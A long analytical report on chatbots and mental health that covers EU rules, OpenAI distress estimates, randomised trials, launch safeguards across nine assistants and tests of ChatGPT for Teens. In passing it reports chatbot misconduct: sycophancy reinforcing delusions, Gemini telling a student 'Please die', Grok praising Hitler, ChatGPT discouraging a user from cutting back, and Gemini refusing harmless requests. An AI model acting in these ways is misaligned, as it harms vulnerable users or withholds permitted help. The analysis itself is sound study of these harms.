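Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026, when a duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system also took effect. The Act does not require a regulator to approve a chatbot before release. Companies that have signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI,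 Google and Anthropic, promise to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market.

### Products already in use

A rule adopted after a product's release can still protect people who already use it. Italy made existing ChatGPT users declare their age the next time they logged in, and SB 243 covers companion chatbots that were on the market before it passed. But new duties like California's generally do not apply to earlier conduct, so the Garcia and Raine families had to rely on older negligence and product liability laws.

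The EU gave developers extra time, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into line with its duties on general-purpose models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT almost 18 months before that deadline.

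## What studies of users as a whole show

Lawsuits and news reports describe people whom chatbots may have harmed. They don't show how often chatbots harm people, or how many people they have helped.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its users were typical of the world's population, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or roughly 300 a day. Nearly all would have used the chatbot shortly before they died, and some would have told it how they felt.

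The true number could be well above or below that. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that OpenAI's method counts accounts and browser cookies, so one person can appear several times. If there were 900 million users, the expected number of suicides would be 81,000. The expected number also depends on users' ages and countries, because suicide rates vary widely with both.

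If ChatGPT contributed to 2,000 of these deaths a year and prevented 3,000 others, the total would fall by 1,000. But 2,000 families would have a real grievance, and courts and newspapers would hear mostly from them. If it contributed to 3,000 and prevented 2,000, the total would rise by 1,000 and the news would look much the same. The more than 50 lawsuits against OpenAI are compatible with either case.

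The regret argument can still hold if chatbots do more good than harm. If a better crisis response at launch would have prevented half of the 2,000 deaths while still saving the other 3,000 lives, launching without it was a serious mistake even though the product reduced suicide overall. The most useful studies therefore compare the same chatbot with and without a particular safeguard.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

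In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The last column below assumes that the percentages have not changed since.

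| Sign | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign.

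To make these estimates, OpenAI described each kind of conversation in detail, checked the descriptions with outside mental health experts, and looked for matches in real use. It warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved, and that its system flags some conversations by mistake in order to catch enough of those that do match.

Such mistakes can badly distort a count of something rare. Suppose one user in 2,000 is in danger, and a detector catches 80 per cent of those users but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag 0.14 per cent of all users, nearly three times the true rate, and fewer than three in ten of those flagged would be in danger. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates, so the real numbers could be much lower. They could also be higher, because many people hide what they are planning.

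Even perfect counts would measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. A far higher share of a crisis line's callers are suicidal, because people call when they are already in crisis. People also seek out chatbots because they are already struggling. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of German psychotherapy patients, cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 per cent of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. In an American government survey, about 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so it is not surprising that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users show signs of one in a given week.

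Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, because people have to use ChatGPT to become attached to it. But some of the attached users would otherwise have depended on a person, a game or nothing, and the count does not measure whether they are worse off.

The October post is better evidence about what OpenAI could have done sooner. The company had worked with more than 170 clinicians and estimated that its updated model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory replies in these conversations than the version of 15 August. OpenAI also said, almost three years after launching ChatGPT, that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

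### How chatbots answer questions about suicide

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) reports one of the larger independent tests. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer could be. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies.

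ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that the clinicians rated most dangerous, and always answered the safest ones. They were much less reliable on the questions in between. In the second most dangerous group, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78 per cent of the time, Claude 69 per cent and Gemini 20 per cent. Gemini's caution also led it to decline many harmless requests for statistics.

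The test used single questions with no earlier conversation, so it could not detect safeguards that weaken over weeks. It also recorded only whether a chatbot answered, not whether the answer hurt anyone. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 papers, also reports that chatbots' replies generally fell short of clinical standards in studies that used invented patients.

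From its own tests, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed reliable in more than 95 per cent of long conversations chosen because they were likely to make the model fail. In a separate set of over 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model followed OpenAI's rules 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the earlier GPT-5. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so some of the remaining failures may reflect disagreement about what a good reply is.

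### Trials of ordinary use

Trials that randomly assign who uses chatbots, or how, can show what effects chatbots cause. The best-known is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

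On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Those who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. This does not prove that heavy use causes loneliness, though news reports often treated it as proof, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The average change does not show ChatGPT's effect either, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change.

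The random assignment does support some smaller conclusions. People told to discuss personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than those who could discuss anything, but they were also less dependent on the chatbot.

Trial participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas Adam Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by the end. Even with longer use, a trial of this size would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

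*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that few studies compare chatbot use with abstention. Zhao, Wang and colleagues made this comparison in a trial from November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

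Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, an effect about as large as the gain in well-being from giving up Facebook for four weeks. People also saw others in person more often. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. The trial found no significant effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working. Two weeks after the trial ended, the group that had abstained for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

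If 10 per cent of users would be seriously lonely without AI, and AI raises loneliness among users in general by 0.10 standard deviations, the share who are seriously lonely would rise to about 11.9 per cent, or 19 million more people per billion users.

There are several reasons to treat the result cautiously. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just agreed to give up AI may make a point of seeing friends. The two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. The effect was no larger among people who used AI more each day, though it was larger among those who had older accounts. The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those who value it most and probably some who depend on it most.

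This result seems to contradict experiments in which chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen person. Both sets of findings can be true, because a chatbot may help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, while people who routinely ask chatbots their questions may lose some of the small conversations that maintain friendships.

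### Friendlier and more flattering models

Two other large trials changed the chatbot's behaviour, so they are more useful for judging what a company should build. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. They assigned 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

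Models that sought a relationship made people sadder about ending conversations, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this benefit faded. By the end of the study, these models had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough that an average effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely.

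About 23 per cent of participants came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependence. They calculate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and most of those who showed it were presumably living normally.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested flattery more directly. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that was agreeable, neutral or challenging, or used none of the study's chatbots. People with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version, though they spent just as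 much time with other people. Because both groups used a chatbot, this comparison shows the effect of flattery and not the effect of using a chatbot.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. A company that chooses a version by users' ratings will therefore tend to release the one that leaves them slightly less satisfied with their friends, much as OpenAI did in April 2025. This supports testing for sycophancy before launch. Ibrahim and colleagues found the effect with fewer than 1,400 people, so such a test would not have needed hundreds of millions of users.

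### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

Average effects this small do not rule out severe harm to a few people. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose how such harm could happen. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion.

1. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues are plotting against them.
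2. The chatbot, whose training has rewarded agreement, treats the suspicion as reasonable.
3. The user becomes more confident and states it more strongly.
4. The stronger claim becomes part of the conversation, and the model's next reply builds on it.
5. The user turns to the chatbot more and to other people less, and so hears fewer objections.

A simple calculation shows why this might harm very few users but harm them badly. Suppose a worry raises someone's suspicion by one point, and each further exchange adds a fixed share of the previous rise. Suspicion levels off at 2 points if the share is 50 per cent and at 10 if it is 90 per cent, but it never levels off if the share is 100 per cent. If a more flattering model raises the share by five percentage points, the total goes from 2 to about 2.2 for the person who started at 50 per cent, and from 10 to 20 for the person who started at 90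 per cent. The change would barely show up in a trial of average users.

Direct evidence for the loop is still limited. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in each tended to increase paranoia in the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had assigned the chatbot its personalities, some of which encouraged paranoia. Two of the researchers also report seeing similar patterns in patients at British clinics.

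Long nights with a chatbot may also be a symptom of mania rather than a cause, since someone entering a manic episode often sleeps little and talks a great deal. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reported cases cannot show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors describe a chatbot that supported a patient's delusions, but they considered it one of several influences and not the main cause.

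### The Danish psychiatric records

In a study summarised in Aarhus University's *New research*, Danish psychiatrists looked for such cases in the notes of nearly 54,000 patients who had used the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Of about 10.7 million notes, 181 mentioned a chatbot or ChatGPT, and these concerned 126 patients.

Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Eleven cases mainly involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their condition, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

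Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about 7 in 10,000, but the true rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients could be higher or lower. Doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases. The researchers also counted any patient whose delusions were about a chatbot, and some of those patients would have had delusions about something else if chatbots did not exist. The study is good evidence that the pattern in the lawsuits also occurs in ordinary clinics, but it can't show whether psychosis has become more common.

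Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who co-wrote the study, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His warning came after ChatGPT's launch, so it is little evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen in November 2022. But it came well before the release of GPT-4o and was specific enough for a company to test.

### Measured benefits

The best evidence that a chatbot can treat mental illness comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for that purpose. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen more than twice as much among depressed participants who used Therabot as in the group still waiting for access. After eight weeks, these users' depressive symptoms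 had fallen by about half.

That is a large benefit, but it is easy to do better than a waiting list, and staff were monitoring the conversations. The result also gives only limited support to releasing ChatGPT early, because the Dartmouth team had been developing Therabot since 2019 and tested it on a small group before wider use, as critics wanted OpenAI to do.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among students at several universities. Students with the app gained in positive mood, resilience and sense of belonging compared with those without it. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but more steeply among those with the app. The fall among students without the app shows why the MIT and OpenAI trial needed a comparison group that did not use a chatbot.

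General-purpose chatbots may help in similar ways, but the evidence is weaker. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who already used them for emotional support. Many had turned to a chatbot because they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends. They valued what felt like someone who would listen at any hour without judging, though some also described becoming dependent. For most, the chatbot filled a gap rather than replacing a person. A study of 18 volunteers cannot show how common any of this is, but it suggests that delaying the release of chatbots would have left some people without the only support they had.

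Economists measure benefits more broadly by asking people how much money they would want to give up a product. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) found that American users wanted about $98 on average to go without generative AI for a month. Across an estimated 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people receive beyond what they pay.

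If ChatGPT's first 30 million users had each valued it at $98 a month, holding it back for four months would have cost them roughly $12 billion. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the delay would have been worthwhile only if it prevented harm equivalent to about 900 deaths. This estimate is probably too high, because the 2022 product was much weaker and many users lived in poorer countries. Safeguards added during the delay would also have protected people for years afterwards. Still, critics who treat a short delay as nearly free ignore a substantial cost, which a safeguard that required no delay would have avoided.

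Consumer surplus can also be misleading for chatbots in particular, because someone who has become dependent on one will demand a lot of money to give it up, and the method counts that as a large benefit. The British trial, in which some people missed the chatbot more while liking it less, suggests that what people want can differ from what is good for them.

### Tutoring

The randomised trials of 2026 produced conflicting results on education, even though schools already have tests to measure learning. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and is more than a typical year's progress there. Stronger pupils gained the most.

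*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite at an American university. Across 30 instructors, giving students access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. In a third trial, *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low found that Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, similar to those from Khan Academy without one, and that pupils seldom used the tutor.

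Supervision may explain much of the difference. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas the university students could probably use the tutor to avoid doing the work themselves. Good teaching is also scarcer in Sierra Leone, so a tutor can add more. However, Google was evaluating its own product there, and with only 30 instructors in the American study, a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

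If supervision is what matters, the launch of ChatGPT gave pupils the less promising kind of chatbot, one they could use unsupervised to write their essays. The gains in Sierra Leone are evidence of what a planned introduction can achieve, but they came from a 2026 product, so they cannot be counted among the benefits that a short delay in 2022 would have withheld.

### What could settle the net effect

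Researchers can no longer compare a world with chatbots to a world without them, because even people who abstain have colleagues, teachers and friends who use them. They can still run trials in which people give up a chatbot for longer than two weeks, with enough participants to study teenagers and heavy users separately. To measure effects on a whole class or group of friends, they would have to assign entire schools rather than individuals, as the Bradford trial of social media does.

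A trial to detect changes in suicide would need many more people. At 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, it would need about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent change in the suicide rate. No university could recruit that many. OpenAI has enough users, but randomly cutting off half of them would be neither practical nor ethical.

A safeguard would be easier to test among people already at risk. Suppose the suicide rate among users whom OpenAI flags for suicidal planning is 500 per 100,000 a year. A trial would then need about 330,000 people in each group to detect a 10 per cent change. By OpenAI's estimates, more than a million users show such signs every week. The company could introduce a new crisis response to a random half of them a few months before the rest. Companies already release many features in stages, so this need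 not delay protection for anyone beyond the normal schedule. A trial for psychosis, which is more common than suicide, could measure hospital admissions.

No single organisation holds all the records a study would need. OpenAI has the conversations, the safety flags and the dates on which each user received each safeguard, but it usually does not learn what happened to a user afterwards. Hospitals and national statistics offices have records of diagnoses and deaths but don't know who was using a chatbot. Denmark would be a good place to combine these records, because its health registers cover the whole population and researchers there already use them under strict privacy rules. OpenAI would need to share only the dates of use, the flags and the version of the product each person had, not anyone's conversations.

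If OpenAI started and ran such a study on its own, plaintiffs could use an unfavourable result against it, and a favourable one would persuade few critics. A regulator could deal with both problems by requiring the company to supply the data and letting independent researchers publish whatever they find.

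## Launch safeguards compared across nine assistants

Independent researchers would first need to know which safeguards each product had and when it had them. The table lists the safeguards that nine companies had disclosed around the time their assistants launched. "Not disclosed" means the company published nothing about that safeguard, though it may have existed.

| Assistant and opening date | Access limits | Minimum age and check | Filters | Published pre-release safety tests | Crisis response | First major tightening |
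|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, September 2022 | None | 13 (16 in the EU); stated by user | Sexual content | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | By October 2024: helpline message |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | None | Set in terms; not checked | RLHF and moderation filter | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | April 2023: age gate in Italy |
| Bing Chat, 7 February 2023 | Waiting list | 13; stated on Microsoft account | Searches, messages and replies | Methods only | Not disclosed | 17 February 2023: five-turn cap |
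| My AI, 27 February 2023 | Paying subscribers until April | 13; stated on Snapchat | Instructions against violence, sex and swearing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | April 2023: model told user's age group |
| Bard, 21 March 2023 | Waiting list; US and UK | 18; stated on Google account | Safety training; cap on exchanges | Only for LaMDA, the model beneath it | Not disclosed | February 2024: pictures of people paused |
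| Claude's public site, 11 July 2023 | US and UK | 18; stated by user | Safety training | Yes, in a model card | Not disclosed | May 2025: filters against weapons advice |
| Meta AI, 27 September 2023 | US only | 13; stated on host app | Safety training and filters | Only for Llama 2, the model beneath it | Suggests suicide and eating disorder organisations | April 2025: sexual role-play blocked for minors |
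| Grok, 7 December 2023 | Paying X subscribers in the US | 13, as on X; no separate check | Not disclosed | Ability scores only | Not disclosed | August 2024: election questions sent to Vote.gov |
| DeepSeek's app, 10 January 2025 | None | 14; not checked | Political and other topics restricted in China | Ability scores only | Not disclosed | By April 2025: age check in South Korea |

Every company except xAI, which makes Grok, had announced some protection against output that would embarrass it. Only Meta explained what its chatbot would do if someone mentioned suicide, and no company checked a user's age beyond what the user had typed.

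Companies had good reason to deal with offensive output first. Users share screenshots of racist replies within hours, as Microsoft learned from Tay, but usually only the recipient sees a reply that deepens their despair. Filters also catch offensive output more easily than growing dependence. Neither reason justifies the missing age checks, since most of these products accepted teenagers and only Bard and Claude were clearly for adults.

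### Bard, Claude, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek

Google limited Bard more tightly than most, with a waiting list, an adult minimum age and a cap on exchanges in each conversation. It may well have learned from Bing Chat, whose long conversations had gone wrong only a month earlier. Google was less responsive to its own testers. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one employee who tried Bard before launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that another thought its advice on scuba diving could kill someone. In November 2024, after Google had renamed the product Gemini and allowed much longer conversations, the chatbot told a Michigan student "Please die" near the end of a long exchange about his homework. Google said the reply broke its rules. It was one reply among billions, but a short cap on exchanges might have prevented it.

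Anthropic opened Claude's public site with a new model, Claude 2, and published a model card alongside it. The card reports a test on 328 harmful prompts, including known tricks for getting round refusals. Claude 2's answer was judged worse than a flat refusal in four cases, and staff who read those four thought three were harmless. That is a good result on malicious requests, but the card gives no separate results for users in distress.

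In November 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI by using them as a teenager might. Its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), says the four handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but missed warning signs of conditions including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Common Sense Media called these misses "systematic failures". Claude's age limit should have kept teenagers out, but adults have the same conditions, so the failures matter for them too.

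Meta put its assistant inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, so it reached an existing audience that included teenagers. At launch in September 2023, Meta announced referrals to suicide and eating disorder organisations, which shows that such referrals were feasible by then. Meta's worst failure was in the rules it set. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Because the guidelines themselves allowed these conversations, a better filter for enforcing them would not have helped.

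xAI advertised Grok's lack of restraint, promising that it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The company said that early testers had tried to provoke bad behaviour, but it published scores only for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. In July 2025, after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler in public posts on X. Common Sense Media announced in January 2026 that Grok was not safe for teenagers. Since xAI launched a year after ChatGPT, when rivals had already published filters and tests, it could not plead ignorance of the usual precautions.

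DeepSeek launched later still, and in one respect with less protection than any of the others. Within three weeks of the app's release, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone online, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz reported it. On 20 January 2025, the company published the weights of its reasoning model R1, along with a technical paper on the model's abilities. It added detailed safety results when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper that September, when the weights could no longer be recalled.

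Launch safeguards therefore did not improve steadily over time. Claude launched with more published testing than ChatGPT, but Grok and DeepSeek launched later with less. Lessons from one launch improve the next only if the company chooses to apply them or the law requires it to.

### From launch to safeguard

| Safeguard | Added | Time since launch | Possible at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's turn cap | 17 February 2023 | 10 days | Yes |
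| Character.AI's helpline message | By October 2024 | About 25 months | Yes |
| Claude's crisis banner | By December 2025 | About 29 months | Yes |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 34 months | Mostly |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | January 2026 | About 38 months | Not without data from use |
| ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 | Nearly 45 months | In part |

The helpline messages needed no advance in AI. Google's search engine had been showing a suicide helpline above relevant results since 2010.

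Parental controls were also familiar by November 2022, because Instagram and Snapchat had both introduced them that year. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a parent and a teenager link their accounts. ChatGPT then reduces graphic content, role-play and extreme beauty ideals. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT will not work, keep the teenager's chats out of training, and turn off voice, memory and image generation. If software detects signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and can alert the parent.

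The 34-month figure somewhat overstates the delay. The first ChatGPT did not have voice, memory or image generation, so parents in 2022 did not need controls for them. OpenAI added voice and images in autumn 2023, so the delay for those two controls was about two years. The quiet hours and alerts could have been ready at launch, although the alerts would have required hiring reviewers.

OpenAI released its parental controls about five weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed them with Common Sense Media, and some of the work may have begun before the lawsuit. Even so, the simple safeguards in the table took between ten days and 34 months, so technical difficulty explains little of the difference. Microsoft acted on a widely reported fault in ten days. Character.AI and OpenAI acted to protect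 distressed teenagers at about the time families sued.

Age prediction is the strongest example for OpenAI's view that some safeguards can't be built until the public uses the product. The system estimates a user's age from the times they are active, the topics they discuss, the age of the account and the age they gave. To build it, a company needs records of how teenagers and adults use the product. But OpenAI could check ages without prediction, and had been using Yoti's selfie check in Italy since autumn 2023, more than two years before age prediction arrived. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reported that elsewhere, as late as summer 2025, ChatGPT asked for a birthday but did not verify it. The watchdog's testers set up fake teenage accounts and mentioned their age, weight and intentions, and the chatbot answered them anyway.

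ChatGPT for Teens combines old and new methods. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists reminders to take a break, a study mode that guides pupils through homework, and warnings before they upload sensitive pictures. The reminders and warnings could have been built in 2022 with a timer and a pop-up. OpenAI also wants the model to avoid romantic language, emotional dependence and any suggestion that it has feelings. This is much harder to train, and 2022 models would probably have followed such an instruction poorly.

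### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August, the institute repeated the prompts on similar accounts until late September, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October, the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it had fixed the faults.

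ChatGPT did well at refusing, and generally would not provide sexual role-play, methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. In one sequence it declined to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie number, identified fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as dangerous, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

It was less reliable at referring people to outside help. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to a hotline, a particular professional or a general medical resource.

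| Content of the reply | Before teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Particular kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any referral | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Overall, about six fewer prompts drew a referral, which could easily be chance. About 20 fewer drew a hotline, which is harder to attribute to chance. On depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63 per cent to 3 per cent, while on drugs and alcohol it rose from 4 per cent to 58 per cent. But the Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these changes.

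News reports concentrated on the finding that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the necessary referrals, about 52 of 201. This is less alarming than it sounds, because only about 12 of the 201 replies failed to suggest a trusted adult, so at least 40 of the 52 without a referral still directed the teenager to another person. That is useful advice for most teenagers, though not for one like the Institute's invented 14-year-old, whose mother was dead and whose father was abusive.

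*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the finding and says its own larger data show more hotlines displayed to under-18s over the period. Both could be right, because OpenAI's count would rise if ChatGPT showed hotlines to people who did not need them. The Institute found ChatGPT offering crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit disorder where the Institute's psychiatrists thought none was warranted.

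The sharpest dispute is over alerts to parents. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. The testers did receive four alerts on two older accounts, after hundreds of prompts over several weeks. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one conversation is.

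OpenAI says that linking takes about three hours to take effect and that much of the testing happened before then. That would produce the same pattern, since only the older accounts would have been fully linked. The Institute says some of its new accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and still triggered nothing, but it did not publish how many, which matters a great deal. A fairer test would be to use a linked account for homework for a week and then make one explicit disclosure. Even if OpenAI is right, parents who linked an account because they were worried that evening had no protection for about three hours. The company added the delay to its help pages only after reviewing the Institute's draft.

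To test age prediction, the Institute registered accounts as 19-year-olds and spent seven days discussing puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The testers also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Axios that the system relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some weaker protections in the meantime. Seven days was too short to prove that the system fails, but the test shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version after stating their age.

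Caution is reasonable because a quick age prediction could misclassify many adults. Suppose that 5 per cent of a billion accounts registered to adults belong to teenagers, and that the prediction catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the adults. It would flag 45 million teenagers and 47.5 million adults, and those adults would then have to prove their age to a third party. But a user who says she is 13 gives much stronger evidence of her age than one who asks for help with homework. Waiting two weeks is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 promise to "take the safer route" and apply teen settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age.

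Some other protections were easy to get round. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats begin in study mode, but a pupil can leave it by deleting a short prefix from the message. ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. Fried reports that OpenAI, after consulting teenagers and education experts, intended study mode to be a flexible default instead of an enforced restriction. That choice is defensible if parents understand it. Quiet Hours are supposed to be enforced, but a teenager got round them by changing the time zone on the device.

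The testers also saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Three-hour sessions divided among several chats produced none. The reminder therefore seems to depend on the length of a single chat, although the concern is how long a teenager has been talking to the chatbot. ChatGPT also still presented itself as a companion. When told that friends thought the user talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me," as it had before the launch.

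Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI, as ABC News reports in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), and it helped to design the parental controls, so it is not a hostile outsider. However, its overall ratings are a poor guide to progress. It rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" in summer 2025 and raised that to "high" in October, after the controls were introduced (Common Sense Media, 2025). The October 2026 rating is worse again. The Institute says its tests have become more demanding, so the ratings do not show that ChatGPT became more dangerous as OpenAI added protections.

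All of these results come from adults posing as teenagers. They show whether a safeguard activates, but nobody has yet published evidence of whether it then helps a real teenager. A safeguard's effect also depends on how many families use it. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that parental controls on social media have not helped most families, because people don't understand them or don't turn them on. Most of the teen version's safeguards apply by default to every known teenager, so they will reach far more teenagers than an alert that requires two linked accounts.

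### What a release involved by November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strong filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which is more permissive. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI gave everyone who signed up the same ChatGPT.

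The published testing has grown even more. ChatGPT had no system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through one with sections on biological threats, cyberattacks, harmful requests, influence campaigns and attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions. It also covers testing by two outside bodies, the research group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute.

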